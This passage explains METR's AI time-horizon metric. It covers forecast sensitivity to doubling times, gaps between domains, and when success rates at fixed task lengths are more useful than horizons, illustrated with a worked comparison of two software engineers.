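When horizons double quickly, even a large error in their level has little effect on forecasts. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten, but correcting them would move forecasts by no more than about a year. This is consistent with the formula, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at 3.6 months each. With the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's software, the same error would shift a forecast by five and a half years.

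METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If one kind of work has a horizon a thousandth as long as another's, it is ten doublings behind, or about three years at the current rate on METR's suite. This estimate assumes that the shorter horizon grows as fast as the longer one, but METR's 2025 comparison included too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains catch up or stagnate. METR adds that the date of full automation in any field depends on the last skills AI learns, which an average trend doesn't capture.

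A long horizon in one field doesn't imply a long horizon in another. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that would have given chess computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though they couldn't do an hour of anything else. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

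### When to report success by length

A horizon works best when success falls clearly with task length, the benchmark includes tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, and new models keep mastering the shorter tasks. METR's suite has mostly met these conditions. A score on one-hour tasks would have stopped showing progress once models solved nearly all of them, but the horizon could keep growing as long as METR added harder tasks.

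For office work and most video questions, success rates at a few fixed task lengths are more informative than horizons. A rise from 60% to just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks is easier to check and harder to misread than a rise in the 50% horizon from 31 hours to 1,450 hours, which is what the office study's fit gives for the leading models over the same period. METR recommends percentage scores where length barely affects success. It also suggests measuring how fast AI completes the work, or how much it speeds people up.

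That speed-up can't be calculated directly from a horizon. METR notes that one would need to know how long people take on tasks of each length when helped by an AI with a given horizon, which requires detailed records such as screen recordings.

Even on METR's suite, measuring success at fixed task lengths can show what horizons obscure, such as how little agents with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons differ in ability. Nguyen and Fithian show this in a chart, but its log-odds scale is less intuitive than hours.

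The better measure also depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, while the other wants to hand over the longest job that will probably succeed. Suppose one model always leads another by 1.0 in log-odds and the slope is 0.6. Its horizon is then always 3.2 times as long, which matters to the second engineer at every stage. On the first engineer's tasks, the models' success rates might start at 73% and 50%, but after both gain another 3.0 in log-odds, they are 98% and 95%. The first engineer could soon switch to the cheaper model, while the second would have reason to keep paying for the better one.
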